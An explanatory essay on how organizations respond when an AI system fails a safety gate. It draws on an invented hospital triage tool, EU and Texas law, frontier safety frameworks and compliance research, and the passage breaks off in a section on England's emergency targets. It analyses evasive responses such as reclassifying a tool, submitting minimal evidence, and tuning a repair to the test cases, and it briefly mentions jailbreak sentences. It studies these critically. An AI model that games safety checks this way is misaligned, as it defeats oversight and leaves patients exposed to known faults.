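# How organizations respond to remediation deadlines when an AI system fails a safety gate

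## What is a safety gate, and what does a remediation deadline require?

A safety gate is a check that an AI system must pass before an organization may deploy it, keep using it or develop it further. Legislatures write gates into law, hospitals and banks into their purchasing rules, and AI companies into their published policies on their most powerful models. When a system fails its gate, the organization often gets a remediation deadline rather than an immediate ban. The deadline is the day or event by which the organization must fix the system, show that it complies, or stop deploying, using or developing it.

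Repairing the system is only one way to respond to a remediation deadline, and not always the easiest. A hospital whose software has failed a test might fix it, switch it off, buy a competitor's product, argue that the software matters less than the assessors thought, or carry on as before. How much choice the hospital has depends on the wording of the gate and the consequences of doing nothing.

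### The parts of a gate

Software engineers use the word "gate" for a set of automatic tests that new code must pass before it ships. In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), a paper on AI systems that modify themselves, the developers set these tests before they build the feature that the tests protect, so that a self-improving system faces a target it did not choose. The tests are code that returns pass or fail, so a reviewer has nothing to interpret. In law and hospital policy, a gate usually depends on a person's judgment of a document, which the party under test may well have written.

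Consider an invented hospital that uses an AI tool to sort arrivals in its emergency department by urgency. Its gate has five parts:

1. Who must pass. The duty falls on the hospital, which is the deployer: the organization that uses the system in its work. Only the developer, the vendor that built the tool, can retrain it.
2. Which systems the gate covers. The hospital's policy applies to any AI whose output affects how soon a patient sees a doctor. A tool that drafts discharge letters falls outside it.
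3. What counts as passing. The hospital looks at patients who turned out to need urgent care and works out what share of them the tool had rated non-urgent. That share may not differ by more than 3 percentage points between patients who speak English at home and patients who do not.
4. Who judges. A clinical safety committee inside the hospital runs the test and reads the result.
5. The default outcome, meaning what happens if the deadline passes and the hospital has done nothing. Here the IT department removes the tool's scores from the nurses' screens.

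In February the tool misses 6% of the urgent cases among English speakers and 13% among the others. The gap is 7 points, so the tool fails. On 1 March the committee sends the emergency department a written finding and sets a deadline of 30 April, sixty days later. The department forwards the finding to the vendor, which delivers a retrained version in mid-April.

That leaves two weeks for a retest, and the pass condition now shows a weakness. Suppose that only 100 urgent patients from the smaller group arrive in that time. Even if the retraining achieved nothing and the true error rate stayed at 13%, chance alone would bring the measured gap within 3 points about 15% of the time (taking the 6% for English speakers as fixed). *AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents whose behaviour varies from run to run, deals with thin evidence by adding a third verdict. Its deployment gate is a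 function of the test verdicts $V$ and the coverage $C$, roughly how much of the agent's behaviour the tests exercised:

$$G(V, C) = \begin{cases} \text{deploy} & \text{if the tests pass and } C \ge C_{\min} \\ \text{block} & \text{if the tests fail} \\ \text{manual review} & \text{if the result is inconclusive or } C < C_{\min} \end{cases}$$

Read literally, the conditions for blocking and for review both apply to a system that fails on thin coverage. A deployer whose system has just failed has a strong incentive to claim that coverage was thin.

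The default outcome needs to be planned as carefully as the test. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), which covers AI in safety-critical engineering, defines the gate separately from the fallback, the path that work takes when the gate rejects an AI's output. The fallback may produce nothing, or it may produce something wrong. At the hospital, the fallback is nurses who sort patients by hand. If the department has cut those posts since it bought the tool, switching the tool off is also dangerous, and the committee may hesitate to enforce its own deadline. The policy also doesn't cover March and April, so unless somebody decides otherwise, the tool keeps scoring patients for sixty days after it failed.

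### Calendar dates, notices and events

A calendar deadline falls on the same day for a whole class of systems, whether or not anyone has tested them. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set an April 2026 deadline for federal agencies in its memorandum M-25-21. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, contains several calendar deadlines.

Legislators can move a calendar deadline for everybody at once. The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. It did so partly because the European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament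 research service timeline updated in October 2026, records that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first of those standards came out only in October 2026. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and argues that they only gave Brussels more time. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 gained no legal advantage over those that had waited.

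A notice deadline, such as the hospital's sixty days, starts for an individual organization when an authority writes to it. If correcting the violation in time also avoids the penalty, lawyers call the interval a cure period. The interval cannot start until somebody has found the fault, so an organization that nobody inspects has no notice deadline.

An event deadline is tied to an event rather than a date, and the usual example is "before the next release." The organization controls when the release happens, so a vendor can postpone the check for as long as it is willing to postpone the release.

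The best-known event deadlines in AI are in frontier safety frameworks, the policies AI developers publish on which safeguards their models' dangerous capabilities require. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least twelve companies with one. The common elements were tests that try to draw out everything a model can do, security against model theft, mitigations that range from restricted access to a pause in development, and capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, at which stronger safeguards become due. In the versions that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) tabulated a few months later, Meta would not release a model it rated "high" risk, and OpenAI would halt development at its "critical" level until its safeguards met the standard for that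 level. Most of these commitments are voluntary, and no standardised external audit exists.

A model crosses a capability threshold by becoming more capable, not by malfunctioning, and it is the safeguards around it that can fail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a passage from the framework of G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, that requires the company to have safeguards in place before a model reaches the threshold. If G42 cannot achieve the deployment safeguards, it must restrict deployment, and if it cannot achieve the security measures, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities. It is difficult to know when a model is close to a threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers applied heightened safeguards as a precaution in 2025, some because their early-warning tests had raised an alert and others because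 they could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold.

### Fifteen working days under the EU AI Act

Article 79 of the AI Act covers systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. An EU country's product safety authority evaluates the system. If the system does not comply with the Act, the European Commission's *Article 79* text requires the authority to order the operator to bring it into compliance, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which can be at most fifteen working days, or less if the EU law for that type of product sets a shorter limit. If the operator does not take adequate action, the authority must itself prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall the system. Its measure is considered justified unless another country's authority or the Commission objects within three months.

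A vendor can take a triage tool off the market within fifteen working days (three weeks), but retraining it and gathering enough patients for a convincing retest in that time is much harder, so the limit probably favours withdrawal over repair for all but simple faults. The rule is looser for a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. The European Commission's *Article 82* text requires the authority to order the operator of such a system to remove the risk without undue delay, but sets no fifteen-day limit.

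The 2026 amendments did not change the fifteen-day deadline, since they amend Articles 77 and 95 but nothing in between. They do change the possible grounds for an order under Article 79. That article has applied since August 2026, but the high-risk requirements, including those on bias in training data, start in December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, an authority would find few requirements in the Act that it could enforce against a biased triage tool. Systems already on the market when the requirements start are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A vendor that thoroughly redesigns an old tool to fix a fault may therefore bring it under the full requirements for the first time, which is a reason to keep the repair small.

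For some systems, chiefly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the European Union has also moved enforcement to the AI Office, a part of the Commission. The AI Office can order compliance within a "reasonable period", which has no fixed length. It can also accept binding commitments from the company and close the case. A company that defies an order faces penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it fails to comply.

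### Sixty days in Texas

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, or the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its enforcement rules are in *Artificial Intelligence Protection*, a chapter of the state's business code. The state attorney general must first notify the violator in writing, name the provisions at issue, and wait until the sixtieth day after the notice before suing. The attorney general may not sue at all if, before that day, the violator cures the violation and states in writing that it has done so, has supplied documents showing how, and has made any changes to internal policies needed to prevent a repetition.

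The chapter does not require the attorney general or anyone else to retest the system. Breach of the statement carries a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000, the same as a curable violation left uncured. The heavier penalties are for violations that a court finds uncurable ($80,000 to $200,000 each) and for those that continue ($2,000 to $40,000 a day). Once the period has run out, the Texas attorney general may sue but does not have to, whereas in Europe the authority must step in. The attorney general can obtain an injunction only by suing, so the chapter provides no way to stop a system during the sixty days.

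The hospital's triage tool would probably never get that far. *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (Ferraro and Saber, 2025) describes a law that prohibits only a few intentional harms but expands the state's powers of investigation. After a complaint, the attorney general could demand the tool's performance metrics and known limitations, which would reveal the February result. But discrimination under this law requires intent, and the test found only a disparate impact, which does not prove intent by itself. A defendant that discovers a violation through its own testing also has a defence. The hospital could more easily violate the duty to tell patients that AI is used in their care, but it could cure that violation within days by handing out a notice.

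### The possible responses

An organization that has failed a gate can respond in eight ways, and it can combine them, for instance by withdrawing a system while the vendor repairs it.

| Response | Definition | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Change the system so that it meets the pass condition | The vendor retrains the tool and the committee retests it |
| Withdraw | Stop using or supplying the system | Nurses sort patients by hand |
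| Return to pilot | Cut the system back to a limited trial | The tool scores consenting patients on one shift |
| Change vendor | Replace the system with another supplier's | The hospital buys a rival tool |
| Reclassify | Change the label that says how serious the system's errors could be, and so which requirements apply | The department relabels the scores "advisory" |
| Hand in minimal evidence | Submit the least that the judge might accept | The department forwards the vendor's two-page summary |
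| Seek more time | Ask for a later date | The department asks for another ninety days |
| Ignore the date | Let the deadline pass and carry on | The scores are still on the screens in May |

The deadline is meant to get the tool repaired or withdrawn, and either response is legitimate. A repair is inadequate, however, if the vendor tunes the tool to the test cases and leaves the fault in place for everyone else. Changing vendors is legitimate if the new tool goes through the same gate. Otherwise, the hospital has replaced a tool that is known to fail with one that it hasn't tested. A pilot is legitimate if it is small and short, such as one shift for a month. Running the tool across the whole department for a year is ordinary use, even if the hospital calls it a pilot.

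Reclassification is harder to judge because first assessments can be wrong and uses change. If the nurses do examine every patient before they look at the score, the committee may have overrated the tool from the start. The timing alone proves nothing, though it looks bad when a department discovers this a week after the tool has failed. Whether the tool's use has changed, and not just its label, is better evidence. The EU Act has separate rules for providers that misclassify their systems.

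A request for more time is legitimate if the organization makes it openly, before the deadline, and protects people in the meantime, for example by having a nurse check every non-urgent score. Submitting a small amount of evidence is also legitimate if the pass condition calls for only one number and the hospital supplies that number with the data behind it. It becomes evasion when the hospital picks the least informative material it has and counts on the committee not to ask for more.

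Ignoring a binding date is never legitimate, although it may have no consequences where the gate has no default outcome. Disputing the finding is different. The Texas Legislature allowed a defendant that believes in good faith that it has not broken the law to ask for an expedited hearing or a declaratory judgment.

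## Why might an organization choose something other than a repair?

A repair is often the most expensive response to a failed gate, and it may not be finished by the deadline. A new label or policy document costs little and is nearly always ready in time. Whether an organization chooses one of these instead depends partly on how likely anyone is to check, and sociologists and legal scholars have tried since the 1970s to explain why that likelihood is often low. But organizations also act from duty and professional pride, and many miss deadlines because they cannot meet them.

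### An illustrative calculation

This example uses an invented hospital and invented figures. Repairing the hospital's triage tool costs $2.0m and has a 50% chance of finishing before the deadline. If the repair is late, the hospital must shut the tool down, which costs another $3m in extra staff and lost efficiency. Withdrawing the tool voluntarily also costs $3m, for the same reasons.

The hospital could also downgrade the tool, lowering its label (its consequence classification) so that the gate no longer applies. The paperwork costs $0.1m. If somebody checks the downgrade and overturns it, the hospital loses a further $5m. With *c* as the probability of that, the expected costs in millions are:

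$$\begin{aligned}
\text{repair} &= 2.0 + 0.5 \times 3.0 = 3.5\\
\text{withdrawal} &= 3.0\\
\text{downgrade} &= 0.1 + 5c
\end{aligned}$$

The downgrade is the cheapest option if *c*, the chance that someone examines it and sees the problem, is below 0.58. That level is hard for an authority to reach. An auditor who examines half of all downgrades and catches 80% of the unsound ones they examine reaches only 0.40.

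Now suppose the committee grants a longer deadline, which raises the chance of a timely repair to 90%. The repair costs $2.3m in expectation and beats withdrawal, but the downgrade still wins if *c* is below 0.44. Unlimited time doesn't solve the problem either:

| Chance of timely repair | Repair ($m) | Withdrawal ($m) | Downgrade is cheapest if *c* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.58 |
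| 90% | 2.3 | 3.0 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.38 |

If the authority overturns one unsound downgrade in ten, the downgrade costs $0.6m and no extension will change the hospital's choice. Checking can therefore matter more than the length of the deadline, but it doesn't produce repairs on its own. With *c* at 0.6 and the original deadline, the hospital's cheapest option is to withdraw the tool. On these figures, it repairs the tool only if it also gets enough time to raise the chance of success above two in three.

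A heavier penalty could substitute for checking, but if one downgrade in ten is overturned, the $5m penalty would have to rise to $29m before withdrawal cost no more than the downgrade. The default outcome also matters, because if the authority enforces the shutdown only half the time, ignoring the deadline has an expected cost of $1.5m, which is less than the cost of a repair that is certain to succeed.

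All of this assumes that managers judge a gamble by its average cost. Prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, predicts that people facing a loss will take risks to escape it. Withdrawal is certain to lose $3m, while the downgrade might lose almost nothing, so a manager might prefer the downgrade even when *c* is a little above 0.58. The threat-rigidity hypothesis predicts the opposite, that people under threat fall back on routine.

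George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2006), in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*, reconcile the two by distinguishing what managers fear losing. They propose that managers who expect to lose resources try something unconventional, while managers who expect to lose control do what other respectable organizations do. Managers who can't tell which threat they face make a real change of one kind and a symbolic gesture of the other. These propositions draw on earlier studies and were not tested in the paper. If they hold, an authority that threatens the hospital's budget may get a riskier response than one that threatens its freedom to run its own AI tools.

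### Keeping up appearances

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives the best-known explanation for weak checking. It distinguishes an organization's formal structure (its offices, policies and programmes) from the work its staff do each day. Organizations adopt much of that structure because the law, the professions and public opinion expect it, whether or not it improves the work. A hospital without the expected committees would look negligent, however well it treated patients.

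The general rules that an organization is expected to follow often conflict with the specifics of its work. If it inspected itself strictly, it would only publish a record of its own inconsistencies. Meyer and Rowan argue that it instead "decouples" the rules from the work, keeping the formal structure in place for outsiders while the work follows practical needs. Managers stop collecting awkward data. In one of their examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates. Inspection becomes a ceremony, and the organization relies instead on a "logic of confidence", in which everyone assumes that everyone else is competent and acting in good faith, an assumption that a thorough inspection would break.

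A safety committee staffed by the emergency department's own colleagues has an obvious reason to approve a downgrade without examining it closely, and its members need not be dishonest to do so. Meyer and Rowan stress that this trust in colleagues is not fraudulent, because staff who maintain the formal picture also work informally to keep things running. Nurses who distrust the triage scores, for example, might quietly re-sort the patients themselves. That would protect the patients, but it would also hide the fault from anyone who judged the tool by the department's performance.

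The same article suggests why a department might avoid asking for more time. An organization whose rules don't fit its work can promise reform, but that promise makes its current structure illegitimate. Similarly, a department that asks for another ninety days admits that the tool now scoring patients is unfit, an admission it can avoid with a downgrade.

Decoupling is harder when outsiders can easily evaluate what an organization produces. Meyer and Rowan point out that customers and governments can inspect a car and discredit it, but can't easily do that to a high school graduate. If a gate measures the triage tool's error gap, outsiders can evaluate the tool much as they would a car, so the hospital has much less room for ceremonial compliance than it would under a gate that requires "appropriate governance."

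The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied that kind of vagueness in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). According to *Organizations and Law*, from the podcast Talking About Organizations, the US Civil Rights Act outlawed discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin without clearly defining discrimination. Employers had to work out what the word meant and how to measure their compliance. They often responded with symbolic compliance, creating policies, jobs and documents that signalled compliance without changing what the law was meant to change.

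In *Working law*, Edelman later studied how courts treated these policies. Companies' ideas of what compliance looks like gradually influenced the lawyers on both sides and the judges. This kind of influence is worse for a safety gate than a lack of inspectors. If reviewers have come to accept an impact assessment as proof of safety, they can examine every file and still overturn nothing, so *c* stays near zero. As evidence that the policies failed, Edelman points out, among other things, that women and minorities remain underrepresented and less well paid in workplaces that have them. These gaps also have other causes, so they cannot show on their own how much of the policies is symbolic.

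Ramoglu, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen argue in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* that policymakers often promote practices as rituals and silently expect organizations to treat them that way. Theories of decoupling usually assume instead that the authority wants the practice to be carried out. A remediation deadline without a default outcome might be such a ritual. An organization that ignores it may have understood the authority correctly, or may equally have mistaken a shortage of inspectors for a lack of interest.

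### Obeying the words

Research on tax and accounting suggests that precise rules don't cure the symbolic compliance that vague rules can invite. *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, 1991) describes "creative compliance", which means satisfying a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) contrasts this with paying a tax bill willingly, paying it but complaining, and breaking the law. People who comply creatively have their lawyers restructure the transaction until the rule no longer covers it.

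For example, household-name British companies in the 1980s routinely used "orphan subsidiaries" to keep debts out of their accounts. Companies had to include the debts of their subsidiaries, and under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled the composition of B's board. So A would take exactly half of the shares and its bank the other half, and each would appoint half of the directors. A's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one, so A controlled every decision. B still met neither part of the definition, so A did not have to include its debts.

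Because the legal definition of a subsidiary was exact, lawyers could see how to stay just outside it. The hospital's policy covers AI that affects how soon a patient sees a doctor, and a department might try to avoid it by renaming the urgency score a "complexity score" and leaving nurses to infer the urgency. McBarnet describes attempts to close such gaps by judging substance over form. In 1989, Parliament replaced the subsidiary test with a broader one based on whether the parent actually dominated the other company. A broad test gives the authority more power to object, but it also brings back some of the ambiguity that worried Edelman. Whatever the wording, someone still has to look at how the hospital uses the tool.

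Creative compliance also reduces the penalty for being caught. A company that loses in court has made a legal argument that failed, which McBarnet notes protects it from the stigma and sanctions of plain non-compliance. The $5m in the illustrative calculation may therefore be too high. If overturning the downgrade only forced the hospital into the $3m shutdown it was trying to avoid, the downgrade would beat withdrawal unless *c* exceeded 0.97. It would beat even a repair with a 90% chance of success for values of *c* up to 0.73.

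McBarnet's research is based on in-depth interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators. These interviews are good evidence of how the techniques work, but not of how often an ordinary hospital would use them. Creative compliance takes money and expertise that a small deployer may not have.

### Doing everything the policy requires

An organization can also carry out its policy faithfully and achieve little. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish a gap between policy and practice, which is what most people mean by decoupling, from a gap between means and ends. Suppose the hospital follows its policy by retraining the tool, testing it every month and sending the results to the committee on time. The test compares patients by language, but the tool's worst errors now affect people over eighty, so this work makes those patients no safer.

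Bromley and Powell argue that this gap has become the more common and consequential of the two, because demands for transparency push organizations to do what they have announced. Their article reviews existing research, so the claim about frequency is an interpretation rather than a count. Where it is hard to see whether an activity serves its goal, they expect organizations to grow more complex, reform themselves continually, and often divert resources from their core work to monitoring.

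A repair after a failed gate can therefore be real work and still miss the danger. An auditor who confirms that the hospital followed its remediation plan will not notice the problem. To find it, someone has to look at what happens to patients. Research on corporate social responsibility has moved in the same direction. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls for researchers to study how such activities affect society and the environment, not just whether companies carry them out.

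### Oliver's five strategies

In 1991 the management scholar Christine Oliver arranged organizations' responses to outside demands on a scale from passive to active. Gutiérrez Rincón, in *Beyond the internal dynamics of organizational responses to conflicting institutional demands*, sets out the five strategies on it. They fit the responses to a failed gate fairly well:

| Oliver's strategy | Meaning | Response to a failed gate |
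|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Do what the demand requires | Repair, withdraw, or change to a vendor whose tool passes the gate |
| Compromise | Conform in part, or bargain | Return to pilot, seek more time, or hand in minimal evidence |
| Avoidance | Remove the need to conform | Reclassify, or change to a vendor whose tool escapes the gate |
| Defiance | Openly reject the demand | Ignore the date, or dispute the finding |
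| Manipulation | Change the demand itself | Press the committee to loosen the pass condition |

The eight responses to a failed gate don't fit the categories exactly, because selectively choosing evidence is a form of avoidance but an honest reclassification isn't. None of the eight is manipulation, since a hospital department can seldom rewrite its gate, although an AI developer that sets its own capability thresholds can.

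Oliver expected the choice to depend on five things: why the authority makes the demand, who makes it and how much the organization depends on them, whether the demand fits the organization's goals, whether it has legal force, and how uncertain and interconnected the organization's environment is. The illustrative calculation covers little beyond legal force and its price. For example, it doesn't account for a hospital that complies with a committee that has no enforcement power because the same people will decide the hospital's funding next year.

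Both the calculation and Oliver's scheme treat the organization as a single decision-maker. In 2010, Anne-Claire Pache and Filipe Santos revised the scheme to include the groups inside an organization, which interpret outside demands and may take different sides. At the hospital, the safety committee might want the tool turned off, the finance office might already have spent the savings, and the doctors might disagree among themselves. Gutiérrez Rincón considers this a useful addition but notes that there was no evidence that the complete model predicts what organizations do. Gutiérrez Rincón also objects to the assumption that every response results from rational choice, since organizations decide through social interaction.

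### Duty, professional norms and reputation

Many managers would refuse to sign a false downgrade even if nobody could discover it. In the calculation, that reluctance counts as a cost to the hospital whether or not anyone checks. If signing troubled the managers as much as losing $1m, the downgrade would be the cheapest option only when *c* was below 0.38, down from 0.58. For someone with a strong enough sense of duty, no value of *c* would make it acceptable.

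But people may feel bound by a rule's purpose rather than its terms. *Creative Non-compliance* (Meers, Halliday and Tomlinson, 2021) describes people who broke the letter of the Covid-19 lockdown restrictions but said they kept to the spirit. This is the reverse of the orphan subsidiary. A doctor who believes, perhaps wrongly, that the triage tool saves lives could let the deadline pass with a clear conscience. The study concerns individuals' private conduct, so it supports the general point about duty more than any prediction about hospitals.

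Meyer and Rowan observe that professional status binds both supervisors and subordinates to act in good faith. This gives a clinician a reason to insist on a proper repair, but it also gives the supervisor a reason not to inspect the clinician's work. They base this on observations about how such organizations run and do not measure which effect is larger.

Reputation has been studied more directly. Gutiérrez Rincón cites studies from 1994 and 2009 to support the view that media exposure can strengthen or erode a company's legitimacy and so affect how it responds to outside pressure. Large organizations attract more attention from the state, the press and the professions, which gives them a strong incentive to protect their standing. If an exposed downgrade cost the hospital another $5m in reputation, the downgrade would be cheapest only below a *c* of 0.29. Unlike duty, fear for reputation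 does not affect an organization's choice when discovery is unlikely. It can also make symbolic compliance more attractive, because a well-publicised ethics board may reassure journalists sooner than a retrained model would.

### Unwilling and unable

An organization that misses a deadline may have decided not to comply, or it may have tried and failed. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Companies under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without central coordination, the gap between policy and practice tended to be deliberate when outsiders knew much less than the company did, and unplanned when outsiders wanted incompatible things. The study doesn't establish how common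 each pattern is among hospitals or government agencies, but it does show that some gaps are not calculated. Durand, Hawn and Ioannou (2019), in *Willing and Able*, have since proposed a general model of how organizations respond to such pressures.

What an authority should do depends on whether a hospital is unwilling or unable to repair its tool. Suppose a hospital has a 90% chance of repairing its tool successfully, but only a 10% chance that anyone would overturn a downgrade. The downgrade costs it $0.6m and the repair $2.3m. This hospital is unwilling, and more time or free technical advice will not change its choice. Now suppose a hospital has no data scientists and its vendor has stopped answering emails, so it has only a 10% chance of completing a repair in time. Its expected repair cost is $4.7m. If detection were certain, this hospital would switch the tool off instead of downgrading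 it, but it still would not repair it. A repair would require someone to supply the missing staff, put pressure on the vendor or allow much more time.

To an outsider, a hospital that can't repair its AI tool may look identical on the day of the deadline to one that doesn't want to, because each submits an incomplete file and an apology. Their earlier conduct is more informative. A hospital that can't make the repair should be able to produce its requests to the vendor, its failed retests and an early warning that it would be late. An unwilling hospital can fabricate some of this, but a failed retest with the underlying data is harder to fake than a letter about limited resources. Sometimes a hospital can't make the repair because of its own earlier decision. If it bought an AI tool and chose not to pay for anyone who could test it, it was bound to have trouble repairing the tool within sixty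 days.

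## What have deadlines achieved in other regulated fields?

Software vendors, hospitals, drug regulators, railways and factories have all worked to deadlines for long enough that researchers can measure the results. Many of them sped up, but several also found easier ways to meet their deadlines. It is often hard to tell which happened because the organizations facing the deadlines supplied the data.

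### Software flaws and automatic publication

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for undiscovered security flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. When it finds one, it privately tells the vendor, which then has 90 days to release a fix (Google Project Zero, 2019, updated July 2025). If the vendor meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the fix. If there is no fix by day 90, the team publishes the details anyway. A vendor can get 14 extra days only if it commits to releasing the fix within them.

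Vendors nearly always meet the deadline if the 14-day grace period is included. Between February 2015, when the grace period began, and July 2025, the team counted 1,927 flaws. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period, or 96.9% in total. The team published the other 60 without a fix. The grace period doesn't seem to have made vendors slower. The team's lifetime totals imply that vendors met the 90-day deadline for about 83% of flaws before the grace period existed and for about 85% since. Release schedules probably explain some of the late fixes. Microsoft, which issues updates monthly, needed the grace period for 19% of the flaws it fixed from 2019 to 2021, while Google needed it for 4%, according to figures from Schoen (2022), a member of the team.

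It is less certain that the deadline caused the faster fixes. Google's researchers had reported flaws without deadlines for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months or never came. By 2021 the average fix took 52 days. But this comparison has no control group, and the software industry changed in many other ways during those years. Schoen also warns that vendors may act faster on Project Zero's reports than on most others, because they trust the reports and know that the team will publish. Google Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of those without deadlines, so part of the gain may have come from delaying other repairs.

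Under the rule, a vendor can't avoid publication by downgrading a flaw. If the vendor says the flaw is not a security problem or declines to fix it, the team treats the report as an ordinary bug and publishes the details with its own assessment of the vendor's reply. From 2019 to 2021, vendors declined to fix only 14 of 376 reported flaws.

The rule has been less successful at getting vendors to fix flaws thoroughly. In its early years the team published as soon as a fix was out, and it grew worried that some vendors were "papering over the cracks", according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*. In 2020 it began waiting the full 90 days even when a flaw had already been fixed, to give vendors less reason to rush. It adopted the present 30-day wait a year later.

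A fix also has to reach the people who need it. Willis (2025) describes an "upstream patch gap", in which, for example, a chip maker has finished a fix but the phone makers that use its chips have not yet built it into their products. Even within one company, release can take longer than repair. Schoen found that developers of three open-source web browsers took an average of 8.8 days to write a public fix and another 37.3 days to ship it. Similarly, when a vendor retrains a hospital's triage tool, the new version protects nobody until the hospital has tested and installed it. A deadline that binds only the vendor would not cover the hospital's testing and installation.

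An AI auditor could copy the publication rule without any legal power, as long as its contract didn't forbid publishing. But it would find repairs harder to judge than a security researcher does, who can rerun the original attack and see whether it still works. The auditor can only estimate a retrained triage tool's error rate, and the retraining may have moved the errors to patients the test doesn't cover.

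Publishing some AI failures may also be more dangerous than publishing software flaws. Google Project Zero argues that its disclosures barely help attackers, because it typically reveals one link in a chain of flaws and using it still takes difficult work. That argument is weaker for a sentence that switches off a chatbot's safeguards, because anyone could copy it.

### Binding dates without a penalty

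The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to be using. In 2021 it ordered civilian federal agencies to fix every flaw in the catalogue by a set date. Agencies had to report their progress, but CISA did not penalize those that were late, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

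The order still appears to have had an effect. In 2023 CISA reported that the share of catalogued flaws left exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72% at federal agencies and by 31% among state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used its scanning service but did not have to obey the order. CISA was assessing its own programme, and the two groups also differ in money and staff. But Bitsight, an outside company that rates organizations' security, found that federal agencies were 63% more likely than other organizations to meet the catalogue's deadlines, according to The Record. About 40% of the others met them, which would put the agencies at roughly 65%.

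That is far below the 97% that software vendors achieve under Project Zero's rule, and it is tempting to credit the automatic consequence. But the two deadlines differ in almost every other respect as well:

| | Project Zero's rule | CISA's 2021 order |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The vendor that wrote the software | The agency that uses it |
| Task | Write and release one fix | Apply the fix to every affected machine |
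| Time allowed | 90 days, plus 14 if a fix is on its way | Typically two to four weeks |
| If the date passes | Google publishes the flaw | The agency reports that it is late |

An agency with two weeks to update thousands of computers would miss more deadlines than a software vendor even if the penalties were identical, so comparing the two can't show how much an automatic consequence adds. Google's experience before and after it began setting deadlines is better evidence, because the same company was reporting the same kind of flaw in both periods. CISA's figures are evidence that a binding date can change behaviour without a penalty, at least where agencies must report on themselves to a central authority.

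Whoever imposes an automatic consequence also needs to be able to tolerate it. Google loses little by publishing a flaw, so vendors believe that it will. Even so, Google had extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases, including the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in computer processors, which got 216 days. A safety committee's threat to switch off a triage tool is less believable when the hospital has too few nurses to do the tool's work, and a department that expects leniency has less reason to finish the repair.

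In 2025, organizations fully fixed 26% of the flaws in the catalogue, down from 38% the year before, according to a Verizon report quoted by the security company Tenable. These figures cover organizations in general, so they don't show that federal agencies fixed a smaller share.

In June 2026 CISA replaced the order with a stricter one. Agencies must now fix, disable or disconnect systems with the most dangerous flaws within three days. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) attributes the change partly to hackers' use of AI. In late October CISA gave agencies until that Thursday to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). Such a short limit is workable because the new order lets agencies disconnect a system they can't repair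 in time.

CISA (2026) also allows agencies to defer action on lower-risk flaws. This lets them concentrate on the worst ones, but it makes the risk rating more important. Deployers of AI systems often supply the rating themselves, so a similar scheme would give them a stronger reason to rate flaws as lower-risk.

### Thirty days to correct a privacy violation

California's consumer privacy law originally gave businesses 30 days to correct violations, half as long as the cure period in Texas. In July 2021, a year after enforcement began, the state's attorney general announced that 75% of the businesses notified of violations had corrected them within the 30 days. The other 25% were either still within the 30 days or under investigation, so the share that failed to comply in time could have been anywhere from zero to 25%.

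The announcement shows that a notice from an authority with the power to sue gets a quick response. It is weaker evidence about difficult repairs. Many of the attorney general's published examples concerned incomplete privacy policies or the lack of a link for customers to refuse the sale of their data. A web developer can add a link in an afternoon, and anyone can check that it works. Correcting a biased model takes longer and is harder to check. The figure also excludes businesses that never received a notice. Some of those may have waited for one before complying, since the cure period let them fix violations without penalty. California's voters ended the automatic right to cure from 2023 and let the authorities decide who gets extra time.

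### England's four-hour target

In 2000 the government announced that emergency departments in England would have to admit, discharge or transfer patients within four hours of arrival. It set the target at 98% of patients in 2004 and lowered it to 95% in 2010. Managers who kept missing the target risked their jobs. In 2011/12 a hospital that missed it in a given week also paid $300 for every patient who had waited more than four hours, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient.

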